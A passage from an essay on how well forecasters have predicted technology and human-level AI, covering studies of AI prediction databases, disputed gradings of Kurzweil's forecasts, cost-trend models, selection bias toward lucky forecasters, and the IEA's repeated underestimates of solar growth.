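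An AI forecast therefore deserves the higher base rate, around 80%, only if it follows from a trend as steady as the ones Kahn and Wiener could see. It doesn't deserve that rate merely because AI is software and software is information technology.

### Ninety-five dates for AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. To compare these 95, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a predictor saw a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. When a predictor gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something slightly below human level, he used that date without adjusting it.

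Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert and non-expert predictions of AI were indistinguishable, and they concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the public version of the data had no column identifying experts. It had eight columns describing how each predictor had reached the date, and one of these, labelled "expert authority", was marked for exactly 62 predictions. That label seems to have covered experts who gave an opinion without further reasons, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Experts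 who gave an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and at least three other people were counted in both groups, because they had given arguments for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them, which gave a different picture:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
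|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Still, the people closest to AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or this may be self-selection again, as with the people polled at the AGI conference. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* favours a version of the second explanation. It identifies two plausible sources of bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. It nevertheless concludes that AI predictions may be fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds.

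Several of the original findings still hold after the correction because they did not depend on the faulty column. Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, so many of these people had to be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, when it could still save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is weak support for the joke.

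Armstrong and Sotala's general argument for distrusting expert dates also still holds. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI gets one attempt and may wait decades for the result. Armstrong and Sotala suggest breaking the problem into parts and testing predictions along the way, which is also the purpose of checkpoints.

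The similarity between failed predictions of human-level AI and the rest is weak evidence against the rest, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012 and every prediction whose date had passed had therefore failed, however good its reasoning. The field's record is bad because people kept predicting human-level AI in "about twenty years" in different decades. Keeping a forecast date fixed at least avoids that fault. If someone named 2030 in 2000 and still names it in 2020, her estimate of the time remaining has fallen from thirty years to ten, and her forecast can be proved wrong at the end of 2030.

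### How grading decides Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has made hundreds of shorter-range predictions, which should make him easier to judge than a forecaster who has made a single long-range one. But people who have graded them disagree so widely that his record could support very different opinions of him.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", a combined 86%. He marked 17 of the others as partially correct and three as wrong.

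Armstrong was dissatisfied with the existing gradings, so he recruited volunteers to mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) reported that 42% of the marks from nine of these volunteers were true or weakly true, and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for the same book's predictions about 2019. About 24% of their marks were true or weakly true, and about half were an outright "false".

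The programmer Dan Luu reached the lowest figure in 2022, when he counted four correct predictions out of 59.

| Who graded | Which predictions | Share right, by the grader's own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| A second group of volunteers | The same book's predictions for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
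| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, for various dates up to 2019 | 7% correct |

Kurzweil and Luu graded different predictions, so strictness does not explain all of the gap between 86% and 7%. Luu used a Wikipedia list that covered several of Kurzweil's books. He chose it because Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86% figure. The list included many predictions for 2019, to which Armstrong's volunteers gave much lower marks than to those for 2009. Luu noted that counting a few borderline predictions as correct would have raised his total to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

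The graders overlap on a few predictions, and their grades for these depended heavily on how they read the wording. Kurzweil had written that cables would be disappearing by 2009, with printers, displays and pointing devices connected by short-range wireless. He marked this correct, pointing out that he had never said the cables would be completely gone. Armstrong had graded the same prediction in a trial run before he recruited anyone. He looked round an office full of cables but rated it "weakly true" because wireless equipment had become more common. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

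Kurzweil also predicted that people would create most of their text by dictating to a computer. He acknowledged that they did not, but rated the prediction "partially correct" because good dictation software had reached phones at the end of 2009. Armstrong marked it false. The prediction was about how much text people would dictate, so the existence of an app doesn't fulfill it.

Kurzweil also predicted that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. He marked this correct because the US Army had some and Japanese companies were selling them. Luu marked it wrong because pilots had already been using head-mounted displays in 1999. If a few specialised users are enough to make the prediction true, it was already true when he made it.

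Kurzweil's reading is hard to defend in some other cases. For example, he predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get near a dozen, he counted every processor in the phone, camera, printer and other devices around a person at a desk, and added that chips with several cores would soon take the total past twelve. Few people reading the book in 1999 would have understood "computers" that way.

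Kurzweil has a better case on timing than his critics allow. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and in 2010 IBM was building one to start work in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil answered that his opponents usually say he is off by decades or centuries, so being late by a few years should count in his favour. Fye and colleagues allowed a ten-year forecast to miss by three years, and the machine would just have qualified under that rule. Kurzweil's mistake was to apply the allowance after seeing which predictions needed it. It would also have been fairer to report how many predictions came true on time and how many slightly later, and let readers decide how much the delay matters.

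Even the number of predictions is a matter of judgement. In an earlier self-assessment, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 of them "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. He later found 147 for that year, and Armstrong found 172. Armstrong's volunteers had to grade some pairs of predictions separately. In one pair, the first prediction was that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and the second was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first was false and the second was true, for a score of 50%, but anyone who had predicted no change would also have got the second one right.

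Grading a prediction with several parts as a single claim lowers the score. When a reader regraded the ten predictions from Armstrong's trial run, he required every part of a prediction to be basically right and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20%, compared with Armstrong's score of about 50%. The reader said that grading sentence by sentence would have raised Kurzweil's score. Armstrong replied that he had thought his own grading was too harsh.

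Many of the 147 predictions also depend on how fast computers improve, so they are not independent tests, and neither were the four AI results in the 2022 tournament. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that a person could predict computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes and get either a thousand hits or a thousand misses.

The volunteers' marks are probably the best of these gradings, because there were many volunteers and they had no stake in the answer, though most came from one online community. The marks suggest that Kurzweil's forecasts did moderately well at ten years and considerably worse at twenty, and that he is a poor judge of his own accuracy. A person deciding how far to trust his date of 2029 for human-level AI should start from these marks and ignore the 86%.

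### The dispute over whether futurists did "fine"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view of futurists in general. In June 2022 he wrote that their track record seemed "fine", in response to a common objection to planning for the distant future, that people who try to predict it always fail. His main evidence was a study by the consultancy Arb Research, which collected old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and graded each as clearly right, clearly wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss".

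Luu thought Karnofsky had rounded the results up. Karnofsky left the middle category out of his calculation, so near misses did not lower anyone's hit rate. For example, if a forecaster had 40 clear hits, 40 clear misses and 20 forecasts in between, leaving out the 20 would give a hit rate of 50%. If ten of those 20 were near misses and counted as wrong, with the other ten still left out, the rate would fall to 44%.

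Luu also doubted that some of the hits were predictions. One passage that Arb had marked as clearly right was a series of questions about whether computers might make professional sport too predictable. Other hits said that something "may well" happen, which is true even if it doesn't happen, or that an existing trend would become somewhat more important. Arb had warned that the predictions were usually vague and almost never named a year and a measurable result. Luu thought this made it a mistake to use them as evidence about the precise forecasts people make today.

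Luu's criticism of Karnofsky's treatment of Kurzweil is less convincing. Karnofsky had read Armstrong's 2019 exercise as finding 12% of predictions true. Luu objected that 12% was the share of all the volunteers' ratings that were "true", and that letting volunteers skip predictions would distort that share. He preferred to average the ratings for each prediction, which put only 3 of the 105 (about 3%) closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

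The 34 volunteers skipped few of the 105 predictions, giving 3,078 of a possible 3,570 marks. Armstrong reported that excluding the few people who had left gaps made no difference to two significant figures. Averaging the marks for each prediction introduces its own distortion, because it pulls a prediction towards the middle of the scale whenever graders disagree. It reduced the share at the "false" end as well as the "true" end, from about 50% of marks to about 30% of predictions. Luu's 3% is the share of predictions that volunteers more or less agreed were true, and 12% is the chance that a randomly chosen mark was "true". Both figures are too low to support calling Kurzweil's twenty-year record good.

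Luu's objection to Arb's study is stronger, although he accepted that the three writers still did significantly better than the futurists he had graded himself. He took those futurists from a Wikipedia list of well-known ones, and none he could properly score exceeded 10%. He found much better records among people he remembered as good predictors, including the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50%, but recognised that picking them from memory could bias the comparison. He thought the better predictors knew their subject in detail and criticised their own mistakes, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything.

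A low hit rate might be acceptable for a futurist who makes bold claims, since a few bold successes may be worth many failures, so Luu looked at which predictions had succeeded. Kurzweil's hits on the list were mostly cautious, for example that the world economy would not collapse and that deaf people would go on getting cochlear implants. The economist Bryan Caplan also succeeded through caution. He had won all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by waiting for other people to say something rash and betting against them. His record is excellent evidence that he can recognise an overconfident claim, but his method would never lead him to predict a major new technology before it was nearly certain.

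Karnofsky also argued that people now take long-range forecasting more seriously. The futurists he reviewed had mostly made casual remarks without probabilities, while the reports he relied on took thousands of hours and were written by people who had practised calibration. Luu replied that effort and probabilities don't help much if the crucial input is a guess. His example was a report on when AI might transform the economy. Its probability for 2100 ranged from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on how much cheaper computing became after 2025, and Luu thought the people who chose that input were not specialists in computer hardware.

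Luu has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because loosely graded remarks by science fiction writers can't supply a base rate for a dated forecast. The remarks are still evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee anything decades ahead. The newer reports may well be more accurate than Asimov's asides because they were prepared with more care, but no one will know until more of their forecasts come due. Researchers have properly tested the class of forecasts that includes the future price of computing, the input Luu complained about.

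### Cost trends that have earned some persistence

Researchers can use past data to test a forecast that a technology will get cheaper at its usual rate, instead of waiting twenty years for the outcome. In a method called hindcasting, they pick a past year, fit the trend only to data from before that year, and compare the forecast with what happened next. Repeating this for many starting years and technologies gives hundreds of results.

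Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), and two performed almost equally well. Under Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

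Wright's law and a fixed annual fall in cost give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production grows by 30% a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years, and the cost falls by about 8% a year. If that growth slows to 10%, doubling takes more than seven years, and Wright's law implies that the cost falls by only 3% a year. A forecaster relying on the annual figure would have to abandon it, while one relying on Wright's law could keep her model but would still have to change the date she forecast.

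Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast the errors grow in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by an average amount μ each year, plus or minus a random shock of typical size K. In the simplest version of their model, a forecaster who has m years of data and looks τ years ahead faces an error with variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

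The τ term in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, since a small error in the annual rate repeats every year. When the forecast period is longer than the record used to estimate the trend, misjudging the trend becomes the larger source of error.

For a held forecast, the error in the date is the more useful quantity. Dividing the square root of the variance by μ roughly estimates how many years early or late the cost will reach a target. The table gives this estimate for two made-up technologies, each with 30 years of data. One gets cheaper by about 10% a year (μ = 0.1, K = 0.15), and the other by about 40% (μ = 0.5, K = 0.25).

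| Years ahead | Typical error in the date, slow trend | Typical error in the date, fast trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 5.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 8.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 30 | 11.6 years | 3.9 years |

The fast technology has larger shocks, and a twenty-year forecast of its cost is typically wrong by a factor of about four. But it improves so quickly that a factor of four is only three years' progress. This may partly explain why forecasts about computing and communication did so well in Albright's review, since someone forecasting a fast trend can be quite wrong about the quantity and still nearly right about the year.

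The same model shows how far one bad year should move a forecast. Suppose the slow technology is twenty years from its target and its cost doesn't fall at all for a year. With 30 years of data behind the trend, the forecaster should make her date about 1.7 years later: one year for the missed progress and the rest because the trend now looks slightly slower. With only ten years of data, she should make it three years later. Critics who declare the trend over after one flat year are updating far too much, but a forecaster who keeps her original date is also wrong.

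Solar power is an example where sticking to a forecast was justified at the time. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs fell by about 15% a year. Solar panels had already been getting cheaper for decades, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have had good evidence for disagreeing with all 2,905 projections.

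Trend models have also done better than experts in a direct comparison. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared trend models with experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies. The actual 2019 costs fell inside the trend models' ranges much more often than inside the experts'. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, so the trend models' ranges were not reliable either.

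One limit of these tests favours the forecaster. They include only technologies with years of cost data, which excludes any that never reached the market. The results therefore apply to technologies that people already make and sell.

They also apply only to the trend itself, and futurists often went wrong when predicting how people would respond to a trend. Kurzweil regards his graphs of computing power as perhaps his most important predictions, and they did better than his predictions about roads and eyeglasses. Patrick Dixon, another of the futurists Luu graded, was roughly right in 1998 that phone lines would get much cheaper. He concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

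A trend can also stop for reasons that specialists see coming. Luu recalls that around 2000, chip engineers widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop producing the usual gains in speed. He recalls that undergraduates learned this in class. At the time, Kurzweil was predicting that progress in computing would accelerate. Someone whose forecast rests on a trend needs to know what has been driving the trend and to check from time to time that the same causes are still at work.

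Armstrong and Sotala draw a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from many people putting in predictable amounts of work, as with cheaper chips, and forecasters predict it fairly well. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859, and they asked how anyone could estimate the time a proof would take. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved, because they know how hard insight is to foresee. If AI depends on new insights, predicting it is harder still, because forecasters don't know what those insights are.

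Many of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database were that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the brain by some measure. Such predictions treat AI as a matter of steady work rather than new insight. The tests of cost trends give forecasters good reason to keep their date for when computers will be fast enough, but they need a separate argument that fast computers are sufficient for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala found that people often left that argument out.

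## Correcting for which forecasters are remembered

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. "People laughed," writes Peter Diamandis, his friend and business partner, in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. Diamandis thinks ChatGPT and its successors changed that, and that the date now "sounds inevitable". As evidence, he lists Kurzweil's successes and cites the 86% score that Kurzweil gave himself. He lists no failures and doesn't mention anyone else who named a date and was laughed at.

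People who turn out right have a strong incentive to keep reminding everyone, while nobody gains much from bringing up other people's failures. The economist Steven Levitt made this point on Freakonomics with the example of Joe Namath, the American footballer who famously promised that the New York Jets would win the Super Bowl, which they did. The show's host, Stephen Dubner, suggested that every team to lose a Super Bowl in the previous forty years probably had a player who promised the same thing, and Levitt agreed. Diamandis had an incentive too, since he was offering a seat at an event with Kurzweil to readers who bought 100 copies of his own new book.

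### How many prophets luck would produce

Suppose 95 forecasters who know nothing about the subject each name a year for human-level AI, spreading their dates evenly over 60 years. Armstrong and Sotala's database contains the same number of dated predictions. Any three-year window then contains 95 × 3/60, or about five, of the dates. Whenever human-level AI arrives in those 60 years, about five people will be able to say they predicted it. If they pick their dates at random instead of spacing them evenly, the chance that nobody picks a date in the right window is 0.95⁹⁵, or less than 1%.

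A blogger at Observational Epidemiology (2010) compares this kind of success to a roulette game in which 100 players cover all 100 numbers and the winner takes everyone's chips. The winner may have a gift for picking numbers, but the result can't confirm it, because someone had to win and any other winner could have claimed the same gift.

Forecasters differ from roulette players in that some of them probably do have skill. Suppose 5% of the 95 are skilled and have a 0.3 chance of naming a date in the right window, while the rest have the 0.05 chance that comes from guessing. One hit raises the probability that a forecaster is skilled to

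0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24.

On average, about six of the 95 forecasters will get the date right, and only one or two of those six will be skilled. A forecaster who gets the date right is therefore nearly five times as likely to be skilled as one picked at random, but the odds are still about three to one that she was lucky.

The 5% was an assumption, and the fact that somebody got the date right barely supports it. The chance that at least one of the 95 gets it right is 99.2% if none of them are skilled and 99.8% if five are. Someone who doubts that anybody can foresee when human-level AI will arrive should therefore barely change her mind after somebody names the right year.

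One person can get the same advantage by making many attempts. Levitt's mother, who considers herself a psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two. A forecaster who has named the same year since 1999 has made only one attempt, so her success would be better evidence than that of someone who kept changing the date. But the public can still pick her out from all the others who made one attempt each.

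### When a bold success is a bad sign

The calculation for the 95 forecasters assumed that skilled people are more likely to be right about the event that makes them famous. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to argue that the opposite may be true for extreme events. Because such events are rare, people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to promising signs predict them often, so they are more likely to have predicted the one that happens.

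In an invented example, two analysts use the same market tests to predict how well new products will sell. Sales follow a bell curve, and the tests have random errors that vary as much as sales do. The best estimate is therefore halfway between the test result and average sales. The careful analyst predicts this halfway figure, while the bold one predicts the test result itself. About one product in 44 is a blockbuster, meaning that its sales are more than two standard deviations above average.

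| | Careful analyst | Bold analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blockbusters she predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of her blockbuster predictions that came true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error, relative to the careful analyst | 1 | 2 |

If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a particular blockbuster is about 91% likely to be the bold type. A company that promoted her for that prediction would usually be promoting the worse forecaster.

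Denrell and Fang's two laboratory experiments fitted their model. People who made wild but successful bets were, on average, the worst predictors. Denrell told Warwick Business School that the wild predictions came from people with a high tolerance for risk and nonconformity.

For evidence from outside the laboratory, Denrell and Fang used the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists, who predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. Over seven consecutive surveys, the economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme predictions (six) had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reported in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

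Another economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of the others did not. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which suggested to him that people had money to spend. In the previous two surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A critic on the trading blog Daily Speculations objected that these data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and disliked the definition of an extreme forecast as one more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The critic also thought the reported correlation of 0.53 between extreme calls and average error was partly inevitable, since people who stray far from the average usually miss by more. But Denrell and Fang were describing that very effect, and the extreme calls they credited were correct, which should have lowered a forecaster's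 average error. The short period is a more serious problem. All the economists were predicting the same economy, so one or two surprises could have decided who looked good.

Halperin and Mazlish's much larger study supports part of the argument. They found that economic forecasts were too extreme at every horizon, meaning that unusually high forecasts turned out too high and unusually low ones too low. But they studied averages across forecasters, which can't show whether the individuals who got an extreme call right were worse forecasters than their colleagues.

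Rudolf Hauser's objection, also on Daily Speculations, is more relevant to held forecasts. Suppose someone had sound reasons to expect the financial collapse of 2008 but thought it would come a few years earlier. She would have been wrong in survey after survey, but investors who followed her advice might have had some poor years and then avoided the collapse. Hauser thought such a forecaster might be worth listening to in future, but a study of short-term errors over three years could easily rank her near the bottom.

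Whether Denrell and Fang's effect applies to AGI dates depends on which forecasters name early dates. Suppose careless and careful forecasters are equally common, and 40% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones name a date that turns out right. Then eight in nine of the forecasters who were right will be careless. A careful forecaster who gave a 15% chance of AGI by that date would not be remembered for predicting it, even if 15% was the best estimate from the evidence at the time.

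Early luck can also build on itself. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model in which the most successful people tend to come from settings where early success brings more success, so exceptional success can indicate lower merit. Futurism may be such a setting, because a futurist whose first correct prediction wins her a large audience will get more attention for her next one than an unknown person would get for the same prediction.

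### Scoring only the dramatic outcomes

People usually look back at forecasts after a dramatic event. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors tried a group of scientists for not warning the public. A court sentenced six of them to prison, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

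In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use a simulation to show that judging forecasters this way can make the best one look worse than a deliberately bad one. The simulation draws 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The outcomes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictable part accounts for a third of their variance. Both forecasters know the predictable part. The best possible forecaster reports it unchanged, while an "extremist" adds 2.5 every time.

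| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always says 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error is about four times the best forecaster's, but he is more accurate on the largest 5%. An outcome is usually in that group because the noise, which nobody can predict, was large. These outcomes average about 2.1. The best forecaster predicts about 0.7 for them on average, and the extremist predicts about 3.2, which is slightly closer.

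Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, as Tichy (2023) explains in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. Someone who predicts a financial crisis for next year gets interviews and sells books if it comes, and nobody notices if the economy does well instead. Competition can add to the temptation. In a model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, summarised by CXO Advisory, forecasters who want to beat their rivals state extreme probabilities and accept some loss of accuracy.

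Tichy's remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and then look at what happened. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance of a financial crisis in each of thirty different years, there should have been a crisis in about three of them. Grouping by outcome makes even a perfect forecaster look biased. For example, on any given day a supermarket will always have overestimated sales of the items that sold nothing, because no forecast can be below zero.

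To learn how far to trust people who predict that a technology will arrive sooner than experts expect, an observer could look for everyone who made such a prediction in 1990, about any technology, and count how many were right. If she instead starts with the machines that exist today and looks up who predicted them, she will find only the successful predictions.

Even with a fair set of questions, the result depends on when people compare the scores. Lewis's overconfident forecaster, who said 99% where 90% was right, scored worse than the crowd even though nine of her ten events happened. Each event that happens improves her total Brier score relative to the crowd's by about 0.02, while one that doesn't happen worsens it by 0.34, which cancels the gain from about 17 events that do. If the questions are independent and resolve one at a time, there is a 53% chance that the first six events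 all happen. Anyone who compares the scores at that point will probably conclude that she is better than the crowd.

### Why knowing about the selection doesn't fix it

Readers who know that examples were chosen for their success may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an online experiment with 1,317 people. One group saw five company founders who had graduated from college, another saw five who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. The first two groups saw the same companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), since each company had founders of both kinds.

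Participants then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, winning $1 if the founder they chose had started a billion-dollar company. Lifchits and colleagues kept only the people who correctly answered that the examples were hand-picked and acknowledged that the bet was about other founders. Even so, 87% of those who had seen graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts. Among people who saw no examples, 47% bet on the graduate.

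Most participants in every group were at least "fairly confident". Of those who saw graduates, 49% offered a causal explanation for their choice, although the researchers had not suggested one. The chance of winning the dollar was only 1 in 500, and people might think harder about a real investment. But the examples were a bare list with a disclaimer, which is much less persuasive than a book or a newsletter.

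The same thing could easily happen with forecasters. After reading about a few people who ignored ridicule and turned out to be right, a reader may come to believe that ignoring ridicule makes forecasters more accurate, even if she knows that the author chose the examples.

Authors choose which successes to include and which feature to emphasise. In an illustration by Lifchits and colleagues, only 6 of 17 successes have a certain feature, a smaller share than among failures. An author who writes about just five of the successes, four of them with the feature, can still make the feature look like the reason they succeeded. A forecaster who revised her date every year and ended up right makes a less exciting story than one who never changed hers, so an author may leave her out.

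Once people know how something turned out, they also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People he had told that a particular outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people he had not told how the war ended. The first group did so even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

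Memory doesn't correct the mistake. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various outcomes for *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). When the participants later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

Hindsight bias can make a forecast that someone refused to update look more reasonable than it was. If AGI arrives on the forecaster's date, her evidence will seem to have pointed there all along and her critics will look foolish, but the same evidence will seem flimsy if the date passes without AGI. Denrell gives the example of people who thought Elvis or the Beatles would not succeed. Their doubts were probably sensible given what anyone knew at the time, and people dug up their remarks only because they had been wrong.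 Someone who had predicted that the Beatles would be more successful than any other artist would have been right without good grounds.

An admirer can also end up praising a forecaster's skill in naming a date while blaming her critics for doubting it. These judgments conflict, because naming an obvious date takes little skill, and critics have some excuse for doubting a date that isn't obvious. Probabilities written down at the time can help settle how obvious the date was. Anyone who later feels that human-level AI by 2029 had been obvious for years can look up the 2016 survey, in which AI researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2061.

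### What a success is still worth

Denrell believes that a successful bold prediction is no sign of competence, and that even two are more likely to reflect luck than skill. That is too strong as a general rule. With the numbers used for the 95 forecasters, a second independent hit would raise the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 24% to 65%. For two hits to be more likely luck, fewer than about 3% of forecasters would have to be skilled, or the unskilled ones would have to hit more often than 5% of the time. The second condition is plausible in a field where careless people make most of the bold predictions, but someone has to check whether it holds.

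Even a collection of successes can be informative if it is representative. Lifchits and colleagues show that if a feature is more common among successes than in the whole population, people who have the feature are more likely to succeed. Suppose 30% of the forecasters who got a date right had held it for ten years, compared with 10% of all forecasters. Forecasters who held their date that long would then be three times as likely to be right as the average forecaster. This calculation requires the rate among all forecasters, which an author who writes only about successes can't supply.

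A correct date is also stronger evidence of skill if the forecaster published it early. Imagine that two years before human-level AI arrives, there are so many signs of it that unskilled forecasters have a 40% chance of naming the right window and skilled ones have a 60% chance. A correct date published that year would raise the probability of skill only from 5% to 7%, compared with 24% for the earlier forecast. Early publication also lets observers choose which forecasters to track before anyone knows who is right, so they can't quietly drop the failures later.

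The forecaster should also have said why she expected that date. Suppose she predicted AGI by 2029 because she thought researchers would copy the human brain in detail, and it arrives in 2029 by some other method. She should get much less credit because her model was wrong. A forecaster with a sound model whose date was three years off may be the better person to ask about the next technology. Stating a model also lets other people test it immediately. Economists could have checked Sohn's idea against consumer spending figures without waiting to see what inflation did.

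Correct checkpoints add evidence that doesn't depend on the final date. If skilled forecasters get a checkpoint right 60% of the time and unskilled ones 20%, one correct checkpoint, added to a correct final date, raises the chance that the forecaster is skilled from 24% to 49%. A second raises it to 74%, as long as the two checkpoints are independent. If the first checkpoint fails instead, the chance falls from 24% to 14%.

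The most useful thing a forecaster can provide is a complete list of her predictions. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming that predictions are independent and have the same chances as before, 0.3 for a skilled forecaster and 0.05 for anyone else.

| What an observer knows | Likelihood ratio for skill | Chance that the forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 5% |
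| She made one prediction, and it came true | 6 | 24% |
| She made ten, and at least one came true | 2.4 | 11% |
| She made ten, and exactly one came true | 0.38 | 2% |
| She made ten, and exactly three came true | 25 | 57% |

Ten predictions that all depend on the same trend in computing power would count for much less than ten independent ones. But the table shows that a reader who hears about one hit, and not about the same person's nine failed predictions, will put the chance of skill at 24% when it should be 2%.

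## Signs that a held forecast should have been revised

Even before a forecast's final date, observers can find out that it needed revising. The forecaster may keep making errors in the same direction, miss her own checkpoints, or postpone the deadline by a year every year. She may also change what the forecast meant, or explain her errors in a way that would fit any outcome. These signs justify suspicion, but they can also appear when a forecaster has done nothing wrong, so observers have to rule out innocent explanations first.

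### Repeated errors in one direction

For about two decades, the International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated how fast solar power would grow in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the agency expected 244 GW by 2030, according to The Economist's *What makes solar energy revolutionary is the rate of growth* (2024). The world reached that level in 2016. In 2015 the agency expected 1,405 GW by 2050, but the world had 1,610 GW by 2023, as Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*.

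The IEA raised its solar forecasts but kept its assumption about growth. By 2024 it expected more than 16,000 GW of solar by 2050, over eleven times its 2015 figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) reports that Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, compared the agency's Outlooks with actual installations and found that since 2002 it had always assumed that the solar market "would hardly grow or even contract". Each new edition started from the latest, higher level of annual installations and projected a nearly flat line from there.

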